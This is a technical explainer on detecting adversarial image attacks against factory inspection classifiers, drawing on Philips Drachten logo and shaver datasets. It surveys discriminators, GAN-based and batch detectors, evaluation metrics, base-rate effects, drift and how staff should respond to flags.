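The row totals give an attack score of 0.85, and the column totals indicate an interrupted print. If the inspection model has labelled the same image "good", someone is probably trying to get a faulty part shipped. If the discriminator instead labels an image "attacked good" and the inspection model labels it "double print", someone may be trying to get good parts scrapped. A yes-or-no discriminator would raise the same alarm in both cases, and staff would have to examine the part to find out more.

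The extra labels make the task harder. The logo collection has only 244 double prints, and attacking them produces 244 altered copies, not new examples of the defect. A yes-or-no discriminator can pool all 3,564 attacked images into one class. Anastasiou and colleagues found that the yes-or-no version was more accurate, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because the six-label version is marked wrong when it mistakes an attacked good print for an attacked double print, even though it correctly detected the attack.

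Whether the system raises an alarm also depends on how it uses the outputs. Suppose "good" scores 0.40, the three attacked labels score 0.25, 0.05 and 0.28, and the other two labels score 0.01 each. A system that uses only the highest-scoring label would not raise an alarm, because that label is "good". A system that adds up the attacked labels would get 0.58 and raise an alarm if its threshold were 0.5.

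Each of these discriminators was trained on a single attack method, so "attacked good" means a good print altered by that method.

Other researchers have used doubled labels to make classifiers more robust, not to detect attacks. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that when the attacks used in training target the doubled network itself, an attack may only move an image from a class to its attacked twin, which leaves the product class unchanged. Aiming each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class avoids this. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) lets an image's label be shared between the twins rather than separating them completely.

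### Why adversarial training cannot raise an alarm

Adversarial training also uses attacked images, but it trains the inspection model itself to classify them correctly. An attacked image of an interrupted print keeps the label "interrupted print". In the tests by Anastasiou and colleagues, adversarial training was generally the most effective way to restore the model's accuracy.

A classifier trained to give the same answer whether or not someone has tampered with the image can't report an attack. Even if it works perfectly, the line discards the misprinted part but nobody learns that an intruder has access to the camera. Anastasiou and colleagues built their discriminator for this reason. A factory could use the classifier to keep the verdicts correct and the discriminator to alert staff.

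Adversarial training can still form part of a detector if it is applied to a second model whose output is compared with the original classifier's. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, called the verifier, to give attacked images their correct labels. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels a part "good" and the verifier assigns "good" a probability of only 0.08, the score is 0.92.

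The process lowers the verifier's accuracy. It correctly classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.0% for the original classifier, so it will sometimes contradict a correct classification. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the thresholds to flag about 5% of clean images, which on a production line would mean a false alarm for roughly one in twenty parts whose images are untampered.

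## Can a discriminator trained only on clean images spot an attack?

The discriminators described so far learned from attacked copies of clean images, so they depend on someone choosing the right attacks for training. Training on clean images alone would suit a factory better, because it has plenty of photographs of ordinary parts and no recordings of real attacks. A detector that learns what normal images look like might also flag any attack, even a new one. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) notes that some detectors avoid attacked images for this reason and to save computing time. The simplest version works poorly, and the versions that work better rely on extra information.

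Industrial inspection already uses clean-only training to find defects. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects plastic vials of liquid on a pharmaceutical line, where good products far outnumber defective ones. Its training set contained 2,815,200 greyscale image patches, all from good vials, but these came from repeated photographs of only 782 strips of five vials. On a test set of 141 defective strips and 120 good ones, it judged about 96% correctly.

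A discriminator trained only on clean images flags anything unusual, so it can also flag real defects. To single out tampering, it has to learn from untampered images of every class, including the faulty ones. That would be hard at Drachten, which has few images of double prints.

### How a GAN trains its discriminator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The discriminator takes an image *x* and estimates the probability *D*(*x*) that it is real and not generated. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the pair a single training objective:

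min_G max_D  E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

The first average (E) is over real images and the second is over generated ones. The discriminator is trained to maximize the total by scoring real images near 1 and generated images near 0. The generator is trained to minimize it by producing images that the discriminator scores near 1. The original experiments alternated between the two networks, training each for one step at a time.

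For the discriminator, this is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section with the sign reversed and generated images in place of attacked copies. A factory could train a GAN on its clean images and keep only the discriminator as a detector. *D*(*x*) runs in the opposite direction to the earlier suspicion score, so a low value is suspicious.

We can work out what a perfect discriminator would do. Let *p*_data(*x*) be how common an image is among real photographs and *p*_G(*x*) how common it is among generated ones. (Strictly, these are probability densities.) That image contributes *p*_data log *D* + *p*_G log(1 − *D*) to the total. The contribution is largest when *p*_data/*D* = *p*_G/(1 − *D*), which gives:

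*D*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*) / (*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_G(*x*))

If an image is three times as common among real photographs as among generated ones, for instance, its score is 0.75.

### A ratio does not measure how normal an image is

The formula depends only on how *p*_data compares with *p*_G, so an image that almost never occurs can still get an excellent score. The following numbers are invented:

| Image | *p*_data | *p*_G | *D* |
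|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print that the generator imitates well | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 0.50 |
| Ordinary print that the generator makes too often | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 0.09 |
| Attacked print A | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99 |
| Attacked print B | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |

Both attacked prints are a million times rarer than the ordinary ones, yet attacked print A has the highest score in the table. A detector that flagged every print scoring below 0.3 would catch print B, miss print A and wrongly flag an ordinary print.

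The formula becomes 0/0 for images that neither the camera nor the generator produces. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined there. A real network still outputs a number for these images, but its training hasn't determined what that number should be. Attacked images could easily be of this kind, since a perturbation moves an image slightly off the thin sheet of realistic images and a good generator produces images close to the sheet.

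*Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) points out that, for any given false alarm rate, the best possible test uses the ratio of how common an image is among normal images to how common it is among novel ones. A discriminator trained on attacked copies learns roughly this ratio for the attack it was trained on. A GAN's generator produces images of imitation products rather than attacks, so its discriminator learns the ratio for those imitations instead.

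Improving the generator doesn't solve the problem, because once the generated images match the real ones perfectly, the ideal discriminator gives every image a score of ½. In *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018) report that early in training the generator produces near-random noise and the discriminator draws a loose boundary far from the real images. The boundary tightens as the generator improves, but the discriminator gets worse again as real and generated images become indistinguishable.

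The best time to stop training is therefore somewhere in the middle, but a factory without attacked images has no obvious way to find that point and could miss it by a single step. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a GAN to look for unusual events in surveillance video and found that its accuracy varied substantially from one pass through the training data to the next. They concluded that an ordinary discriminator "may not be a suitable choice" for finding anomalies, and retrained theirs to distinguish good image reconstructions from bad ones.

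Wang, Zhang and Liu also trained an ordinary GAN discriminator on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested how well it detected images from the other nine. The average AUROC was 0.647, with individual classes ranging from 0.565 to 0.76. Limiting how closely the generator imitated the training images, and averaging the scores of several discriminators, raised the average AUROC to 0.687. These results are poor, but detecting a perturbation is a different task from detecting an unfamiliar class, and a discriminator could be better at it.

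### Cowboy: the unmodified discriminator

Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, tested that possibility with a method they called Cowboy. They trained ordinary GANs only on clean, small images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They then attacked a classifier with FGSM, BIM, PGD and two other methods, and gave the attacked images to the discriminator.

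Attacked images got lower scores than clean ones in every combination of dataset and attack, and the attacks that did the most damage to the classifier tended to score lowest. The gap appeared even when the GAN was only partly trained, so the ratio problem doesn't make detection impossible. Santhanam and Grnarova acknowledge that a discriminator can give high scores far from any real data, and show this in a simple two-dimensional example. They argue from the observation that common attacks don't seem to produce images in those regions.

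It is hard to judge how well the discriminator would detect attacks, because the results include the spread of the scores but no detection rate or false alarm rate. Some real CIFAR-10 images also scored low, and these tended to contain patches and unnatural-looking artefacts. In a factory, dust on a lens or a patch of glare might also lower the score.

The proposed threshold is also too lenient. It is the average discriminator score of a set of images attacked with any one method, and the detector flags every image that scores below it. If the attacked images' scores are spread evenly around that average, the detector misses half of the attacks used to set it. Using the highest attacked score instead would catch them all, but a single outlier could raise the threshold so far that most clean images would be flagged too. Setting the threshold from clean images would be more sensible, for example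 at the score that only 1% of them fall below. This needs no attacked images and fixes the false alarm rate in advance, as long as new clean images resemble those used to set the threshold.

Cowboy also tries to repair attacked images by searching for a similar image that the generator can produce and the discriminator scores highly. On MNIST, this raised the classifier's accuracy under PGD from 2% to 81%, but under BIM only from 2% to 15%. Repair is risky in inspection because a generator that mostly produces images of good prints might fill in ink that is missing from a defective one.

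### Checking the image against the verdict

*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) reports that an ordinary GAN's discriminator often can't detect an attack's perturbations. The paper's detector, first published in 2021, checks whether an image looks like a real example of the class the classifier has chosen, rather than whether it looks real in general.

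Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a double print so that the inspection model labels it "good". A class-conditional GAN, whose generator makes images of whichever class it is given, provides three clues:

- *D*(*x*), the usual probability that the image is real.
- The probability that the discriminator, which also learns to name classes, assigns to "good". This should be low, because the image still shows two overlapping logos.
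- The reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and the closest "good" print the generator can make. This should be large, because the generator has no reason to print the logo twice.

The simplest version of the detector adds the logarithms of two probabilities, the probability that the image is real and the class probability. With invented numbers, a clean image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 would score −0.16, and an attacked one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02 would score −4.4. Nearly all of that difference comes from the class probability, so in effect the detector checks the image with another classifier, much like the verifier described earlier. The published results combine the two probabilities, so they don't show how much the GAN's real-or-fake probability contributes.

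Wang, Miller and Kesidis score detectors by how many attacks they catch while the false alarm rate is below 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. The table shows results for a Carlini and Wagner attack that stops as soon as the classifier picks the wrong label. The last row is f-AnoGAN, an older GAN method that does not use the classifier's prediction.

| Clues used | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
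|---|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities | 0.197 | 0.190 | 0.159 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.152 | 0.025 | – |
| All three | 0.196 | 0.183 | – |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.052 |

The discriminator's two probabilities did very well on the small benchmarks and less well on Tiny ImageNet. Reconstruction error was useful on MNIST but hardly better than guessing on CIFAR-10, where the generator couldn't accurately reproduce even clean images. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 adds only about 0.001 to the mean squared error. In the same study, a similar GAN method reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with errors of about 0.01, which would mask a faint perturbation.

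Factory images may be easier to reconstruct, since the product sits in nearly the same position each time. The vial system of Ferrari and colleagues relies on this. It is also a GAN, but it judges vials by reconstruction error, not the discriminator's score. But scratches and burns are much bigger changes than a perturbation of a few grey levels, so the system's success with defects is only weak evidence that it would detect attacks.

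Searching for the closest image is also slow. It took Wang, Miller and Kesidis about 3 seconds for an MNIST digit and 13 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture, while the vial line allows half a second between photographs. The discriminator needed 2 milliseconds for the CIFAR-10 picture. Ferrari and colleagues avoid the search by training a network that produces the reconstruction directly, in about 0.2 milliseconds per patch.

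The benchmark results are probably too favourable, because the clean test images were only those that the classifier had labelled correctly. This excluded 7% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 39% on Tiny ImageNet. If an inspection model mislabels a clean image on a production line, the detector might well falsely report an attack, because the image doesn't fit its label. A person should probably look at that part anyway.

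The GAN-based discriminator of Boughdiri and colleagues doesn't belong with these detectors, because it learns from attacked images.

### One discriminator for each class

Smutny (2025) used GAN discriminators for a related task, checking images collected from the internet for poisoned ones (mislabelled or perturbed) before training a classifier on them. Smutny trained ten discriminators on MNIST, one for each digit, with 1,000 clean images each.

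With the usual output between 0 and 1, the discriminators often scored most images 0.99, whether or not the label was right. We might expect this from a score that doesn't measure how normal an image is. Smutny removed the function that squeezes the output into that range, which made it easier to set a threshold.

Each discriminator then judged 2,000 images of its own digit, half of them perturbed. The discriminators caught every perturbed image once the budget reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. The threshold was the average score of clean images, which is the opposite of Cowboy's choice and has the opposite fault. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, the detector flags half of all clean images. Smutny considers false alarms a minor problem, since someone only has to review or discard some training images. On a production line, someone would have to check every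 second part by hand.

The same threshold makes results at small budgets look better than they are, because it would flag about half of the perturbations too faint to affect the score, just by chance. Even the smallest budget with perfect detection, 0.2, is 51 grey levels, which is far from faint. With the threshold left at zero, the discriminators were poor at detecting anything below 0.1. These results give little reason to think they would catch the faint perturbations a careful attacker would use.

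Smutny also tested whether each discriminator could reject the other nine digits. The discriminator for 0 clearly rejected them, and most of the others had trouble with only a few digits, if any. The one for 4 failed because images of 1 and 9 scored higher than real 4s. Any threshold low enough to accept the 4s would also accept the 1s and 9s.

Many factories make products that look more alike than a 4 and a 9. Two shavers might carry logos that differ by one character, and an interrupted print may differ from a good one only by a few missing specks of ink. A discriminator trained on one variant could easily accept the other, so a factory would have to test every pair of similar variants rather than rely on an average across all of them. Smutny recommends using GAN discriminators only as a first check alongside other methods.

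### Judging a batch of images together

Some recent detectors still learn only from clean images but don't use a GAN or judge each image alone. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent images with a stored set of clean ones. It measures how widely the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer are spread across the batch, and how those values respond when a little random noise is added to each image.

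To test whether the difference between the two sets could be due to chance, the method mixes them, splits the mixture at random many times and measures the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

On benchmark images, the test detected nearly every attacked batch of just ten images at a budget of 4/255, a far fainter attack than any that Smutny's discriminators caught reliably. But an alarm applies to the whole batch, so staff would have to find out which parts were affected. Zhou and colleagues also tried batches that mixed clean and attacked images, with as few as 20% attacked. A saboteur who only wanted to get one faulty part in a hundred past inspection would attack a much smaller share. The test also responds to any change in the quantities it measures, so a new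 lamp or a new lot of plastic could set it off.

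## How is detection accuracy measured, and what does it mean on a running line?

Researchers judge a detector by running it on test images and counting its right and wrong decisions. A detector can get excellent scores on these tests and still be nearly useless in a factory, mainly because attacked images often make up half of a test set but would make up almost none of the images on a production line.

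### The main scores

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacked images and 1,000 clean ones, and a detector sorts them as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 896 | 104 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 896 out of 1,000, or 89.6%. The false alarm rate is 38 out of 1,000, or 3.8%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 896 out of 934, or 95.9%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is 1,858 out of 2,000, or 92.9%.

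Precision and accuracy depend on the proportion of images that are attacked. With only 100 attacked images and the same 1,000 clean ones, the detector would flag about 90 attacked images and 38 clean ones, and its precision would fall to 70%. Accuracy can mislead even more, because if one image in 10,000 is attacked, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

Making a detector more sensitive usually raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image several times and flags it if the classifier's label ever changes. On CIFAR-10, going from 5 noisy versions to 25 raised the detection rate for FGSM attacks from 50% to 75% and the share of clean images flagged from 1.2% to 1.9%.

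A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of clean and attacked images, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it covers thresholds that no factory would use. If a line can tolerate a false alarm rate of at most 1%, only the part of the curve up to that rate matters. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

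The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the detection rate). A perfect detector has an area of 1 under this curve, and random guessing gives an area equal to the share of attacked images. That share is 0.5 on a balanced test set, 0.83 with five attacked images for every clean one, and 0.0001 with one attacked image in 10,000. The area is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of attacked images in the test set.

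*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves for detectors that monitor AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One detector had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.879, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.232 when attacks made up 2% of cases. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

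### Choices that change the score

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 6,000 clean and 6,000 attacked images, and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training portion. With equal numbers of each, this rule treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. The same rule would fail on a production line, where attacked images may be so rare that the most accurate threshold flags almost nothing.

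A detector's average detection rate also depends on how many of each type of attack the test includes. In a comparison in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), one older detector caught 93% of Carlini and Wagner attacks but only 70% of PGD attacks.

Some attacks alter the image but fail to change the inspection model's classification, and researchers differ on whether to count them when measuring detection. Metzen and colleagues included them among the attacks to be caught, while *Feature Squeezing* reports detection rates for successful attacks separately. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and a detector flags 570 of those but only 200 of the 400 that fail. Its detection rate is 95% if only successful attacks count and 77% if they all do. If failed attacks are treated as harmless images, the 200 flags on them are false alarms.

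The choice of harmless examples also affects the false alarm rate. The agent detector above flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of those chosen to be difficult. A factory detector tested only on typical good parts could look better than one tested on parts with scratches, dust and odd reflections.

Researchers should choose the threshold on images outside the test set and then keep it fixed. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that tuning it on the test data makes results too optimistic. Even a threshold chosen in advance can miss its target on new data. In the agent study, a second detector's threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68% in the test.

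These problems are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 parts

Suppose a line makes 100,000 parts a day and an attacker alters the images of 10 of them. The detector has the rates in the table above, which Boughdiri and colleagues report for their discriminator on benchmark images. It catches about 9 of the 10 altered images. It also flags 3.8% of the 99,990 clean images, or about 3,800. About 1 in 400 flagged images has therefore been altered.

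Precision depends on the base rate *π* (the share of images that are attacked), the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*:

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is 0.0001, so the same detector's precision is about 0.24%, compared with 95.9% on the balanced test set.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of flags that are real. Even if the detector caught all ten, only about 1 flag in 380 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the detector could raise only about 9 false alarms a day. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, more than 400 times lower than the current 3.8%.

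The figure of ten attacks is invented, and it is high. A real factory would presumably have no attacks on most days, so every flag on those days would be false.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about computer networks. In its example, a small installation logs a million events a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000.

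Image detectors have a similar problem. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) compared eight of them on photographs of house numbers attacked with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Six had false alarm rates above 5%. The best one caught 99% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.54%, but on the example line it would still raise about 540 false alarms a day for 10 real ones.

### How many clean images does it take to prove a low false alarm rate?

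A detector may raise no false alarms in a test simply because the test was small. If its true false alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent clean images is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

*f* = 3/*n*

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a factory would need to test about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm. If one occurred, it would need about 47,000.

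The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so even zero false alarms on it would only show that the false alarm rate is below about 0.03%. That would still allow 30 false alarms a day on the example line. The 3,564 Philips logo images that Anastasiou and colleagues used could show a rate below 0.08% at best, and only if none of them were used to train the detector or set its threshold.

A factory could collect enough images fairly easily, since the example line photographs 30,000 parts in about seven hours. Getting independent images is harder. Images from one shift share the same lamp, batch of material and probably dust on the lens, so they are weak evidence of how the detector will behave next month. In the vial inspection system described earlier, the 2.8 million training patches came from only 782 strips of vials. If errors on patches from the same strip tended to occur together,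 the effective sample size would be closer to 782 than to 2.8 million.

Several smaller samples from different weeks, product batches and lamp ages would be better than one long run. Someone also has to make reasonably sure that nobody was attacking the line during collection.

### Using several images

Benchmarks usually score each image separately, but a production line can photograph a part more than once and combine the results. Suppose it takes three photographs and raises an alarm only if the detector flags all three. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.0055%, or 5 or 6 false alarms a day. The detection rate would fall too, from 89.6% to 72%, but more than half the alarms would now be real.

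The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If half of the original false alarms came from lasting features of the part, such as a scratch or an unusual reflection, those 1,900 parts would trigger all three flags, and only about 1 alarm in 265 would be real. A different camera angle might help with reflections but not with scratches.

The factory can also track the total number of flags over time. On an attack-free day, the detector would raise about 3,800 false alarms, and if they were independent, this total would typically vary by about 60 in either direction by chance. Ten attacks would add about 9 flags, far too few to notice. An attacker who altered 1% of all images would add about 860, a clear increase, but an ordinary change that raised the false alarm rate from 3.8% to 4.7% would have a similar effect. False alarms also tend to cluster, for instance while the lens is smudged,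 so real daily totals would vary by much more than 60.

The batch test by Zhou and colleagues pools the images themselves. They suggest running it on a sliding window of recent images, and the size of that window matters. In their paper, an earlier test of this kind detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of attacked batches of 20. Smaller batches also require more tests. If the example line tested its parts in batches of ten, it would run 10,000 tests a day, and a false alarm rate of 5% per batch would produce 500 false alarms a day.

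Each check also has to finish before the next part arrives, which is every 0.86 seconds if the example line runs around the clock. On a modest cloud processor, the noise-based detector of Yadav and colleagues took between 4 and 5 seconds per image. A faster version keeps a running score as it adds noise. It flags the image if the score rises above an upper threshold, clears it if the score falls below a lower one, and otherwise continues. In its best configuration, this version took between 0.6 and 0.7 seconds, which would be just fast enough for the example line. The vial line allows half a second between photographs, so the factory would need better hardware to use the detector there.

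A test set split evenly between attacked and clean images can make a detector look faster, as well as more precise, than it would be on a production line. The slower version of the detector checks noisy copies of an image and stops as soon as the label changes. That often happens early with attacked images, but the detector has to check all 25 copies before it clears a clean one. It needed about 13 to 16 copies on average with the evenly split set, and would need close to 25 on a production line where almost all images are clean.

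### Drift and the camera-fault experiments

Lamps age, lenses get dirty and suppliers change materials. These gradual or sudden changes, known as drift, can make clean images look suspicious. Drift is a particular problem for a detector with a very low false alarm rate.

Suppose the suspicion scores of clean images follow a bell curve, and the factory sets the threshold 3.75 standard deviations above the average. About 0.009% of clean images would then trigger a false alarm, or about 9 a day on a line that takes 100,000 images a day. If an ageing lamp raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 0.3%, or about 300 a day. The factory would have to keep checking its threshold against recent clean images.

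Another approach is to monitor the images for drift directly. Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this at the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering and the carmaker Audi. They used 6,131 photographs of normal and faulty parts from a German carmaker's press shop, taken with three types of camera. They were concerned with hardware trouble such as a defective camera flash, and did not test adversarial attacks.

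The method comes from *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It first reduces each image to a smaller set of numbers, such as the inspection model's class probabilities. A statistical test then compares these numbers in a batch of new images with those in a reference set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed, and the system reports drift when this is below 5%. If each image has several numbers, the method tests each one separately with a stricter limit.

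Jin and colleagues tried all eight combinations of four ways of reducing the images and two statistical tests. They kept 20% of the photographs for testing and used software to simulate six camera faults: salt-and-pepper noise, random noise, two kinds of blur, underexposure and overexposure. Experts from the factory helped make the faults realistic. Across the eight combinations and six faults, the system detected drift in 47 of 48 cases, missing only one case of overexposure.

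They then varied the number of photographs in a batch, using one of the combinations that had detected every fault. The table shows some of the p-values, and values below 0.05 count as drift:

| Photographs | Random noise | Motion blur | Underexposure | Overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
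| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Fifty photographs were enough to detect random noise that changed pixels by up to 20 grey levels. Detecting underexposure, which a failed flash would cause, took about 500. Jin and colleagues recommend batches of at least 600 photographs, the smallest size that revealed every fault. The example line would photograph that many parts in under nine minutes. That is quick enough to catch a broken flash, but the first few hundred parts would already have gone through.

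The system also detected a switch to a new camera type and a batch containing only faulty parts. Both warnings are useful, but they mean a planned camera upgrade or a problem with the press would trigger an alarm.

The study gives little evidence about false alarms. All eight combinations found no drift in one set of unaltered photographs, but one set isn't enough to establish a false alarm rate. With the 5% limit and a test every 600 parts, we would expect about eight false drift alarms a day on the example line even if nothing changed.

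### Can a detector tell a fault from an attack?

A drift alarm alone doesn't show what caused the drift. Rabanser and colleagues included FGSM attacks among the changes they simulated on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images, their best method detected the attacks 83% of the time and a moderate mix of rotations, shifts and zooms 90% of the time. It raised the same alarm for both. They say the method is not a defence against worst-case attacks.

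A detector that compares new images with a reference set can also react to harmless differences. One such detector found a significant difference between the standard training and test images in MNIST, apparently because people had drawn the sixes at a slightly different angle. To find out whether a change matters, Rabanser and colleagues suggest picking the images that look least like the reference set, having a person label them and checking whether the model classifies them correctly. This separates harmful changes from harmless ones, but it doesn't distinguish an attack from a failed lamp, which can be just as harmful.

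A detector could instead learn the difference from examples. In *Discerning the Chaos*, Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024) trained one to sort face photographs into clean, attacked and accidentally noisy. On one collection, it correctly sorted more than 99% of clean images, of FGSM and PGD attacks, and of images with salt-and-pepper noise, and 91% of images with Gaussian noise. It also correctly sorted 94% of images with speckle noise, which it had not been trained on.

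This suggests that attacks and random noise leave different traces, at least on faces. The results were weaker on a smaller dataset, where the detector misclassified about 8% of clean images as attacked or noisy. The tests also used noise rather than faults such as failing lamps or dirty lenses. A factory would need examples of its own faults, and its records might not include rare ones.

Some image changes could be either camera faults or attacks. With blur, for example, the pixels may be identical whether a lens has slipped out of focus or someone has blurred the image on purpose. Jin and colleagues treat Gaussian blur as a camera fault, while *Provable Adversarial Detection* includes it in a list of attacks and reports that every detector it tested struggled with it.

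Evidence from outside the image would probably help more. Staff could photograph a reference part whose appearance they know. A failing lamp should affect that picture too, whereas an attacker who alters only certain product images would leave it unchanged. The check is far from conclusive, because an attacker who controls the camera could also alter the reference picture, but it could help staff decide whether to call maintenance or security first.

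### What should a flag trigger?

Stopping the line for every flag would be impractical at the rates in the example, because the line would stop about every 23 seconds. Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on its cost and on the chance that the flag is real. If a stop costs 1,000 euros and 1 flag in 400 is real, stopping is worthwhile only if an undetected attack would cost more than about 400,000 euros. If half the flags were real, that threshold would fall to 2,000 euros.

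Sending the flagged parts to a person is more realistic. If each check took eight seconds, about as long as labelling a Philips logo image, 3,800 checks would take nearly eight and a half hours. A large factory could assign someone to this. They should check the part itself against the inspection verdict, because they probably couldn't see a faint perturbation in the image.

The bigger problem may be keeping that person's attention. They would find about nine attacks among 3,800 parts on a bad day and none on most days. Axelsson argues that a security officer who gets frequent false alarms would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to investigate each one.

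Taking a second photograph is less work and could clear many flags before they reach a person. It should come from a separate camera with its own connection to the server, in case an attacker controls the first. The inspection model could also check the second image, and a disagreement between the two verdicts would be a good reason to pull the part off the line.

The factory could also wait for more evidence before taking drastic action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, where acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. On a production line, a single flag might only divert the part, while a cluster of flags on parts that the model had passed could bring in security staff. The line would stop only if they found evidence of tampering, or if the parts were dangerous enough to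 justify the cost. Waiting would work poorly against an attacker who needs only one faulty part to get through.

An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) shows that small changes to text can make a detector report an attack while the classifier still gives the right answer. On a production line, such false alarms could overload staff with checks and persuade them to raise the threshold or switch the detector off, which would make a real attack easier. Axelsson mentions a similar weakness in ordinary alarm systems, which are best circumvented in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

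The factory therefore has to decide in advance what to do when the detector flags more images than people can check. If it lets unchecked parts through, an attacker can get a faulty part through among them. If it holds them all back, false alarms alone could stop production.

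## What happened when detectors were tested on factory images?

In existing tests, discriminators and simple clustering methods separated clean product images from heavily altered ones, but these tests provide little evidence about faint attacks. No published test of a learned discriminator on factory images appears to give both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, so the example line in the previous section used rates from a benchmark. The two tests closest to a real production line both date from 2022 and used images from the Philips factory in Drachten.

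### Ten attacks on shaver parts and logos

Anastasiou and colleagues used two image collections. One is the set of 3,564 logo prints described earlier. The other contains 592 photographs of a decorative shaver part: 203 of normal parts, 198 of parts with flow lines (streaks left as molten plastic fills a mould) and 191 of parts with marks. This second collection is difficult to classify even without an attacker, because normal parts and those with flow lines look very similar.

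They trained a small CNN on each collection and attacked it with ten methods from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. The main settings were as follows, with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Attack | Settings |
|---|---|
| FGSM | budget 1.0, one step |
| BIM | budget 0.3, 5 steps |
| PGD | budget 0.3, 10 steps |
| Square Attack | budget 0.3, 100 steps |
| Carlini and Wagner (L∞) | budget 0.3, 5 steps |
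| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | no fixed budget, 5 steps |
| DeepFool | no fixed budget, 5 steps |
| NewtonFool | no fixed budget, 5 steps |
| Rotation and shift | up to 30 degrees and 10% of the image |
| Universal perturbation | budget 10.0 |

NewtonFool resembles DeepFool, but its small steps lower the model's confidence in its current label.

None of the attacks targeted a particular label, so turning a "double print" into an "interrupted print" counted as a success. The results therefore don't measure how often an attacker could get a faulty part shipped.

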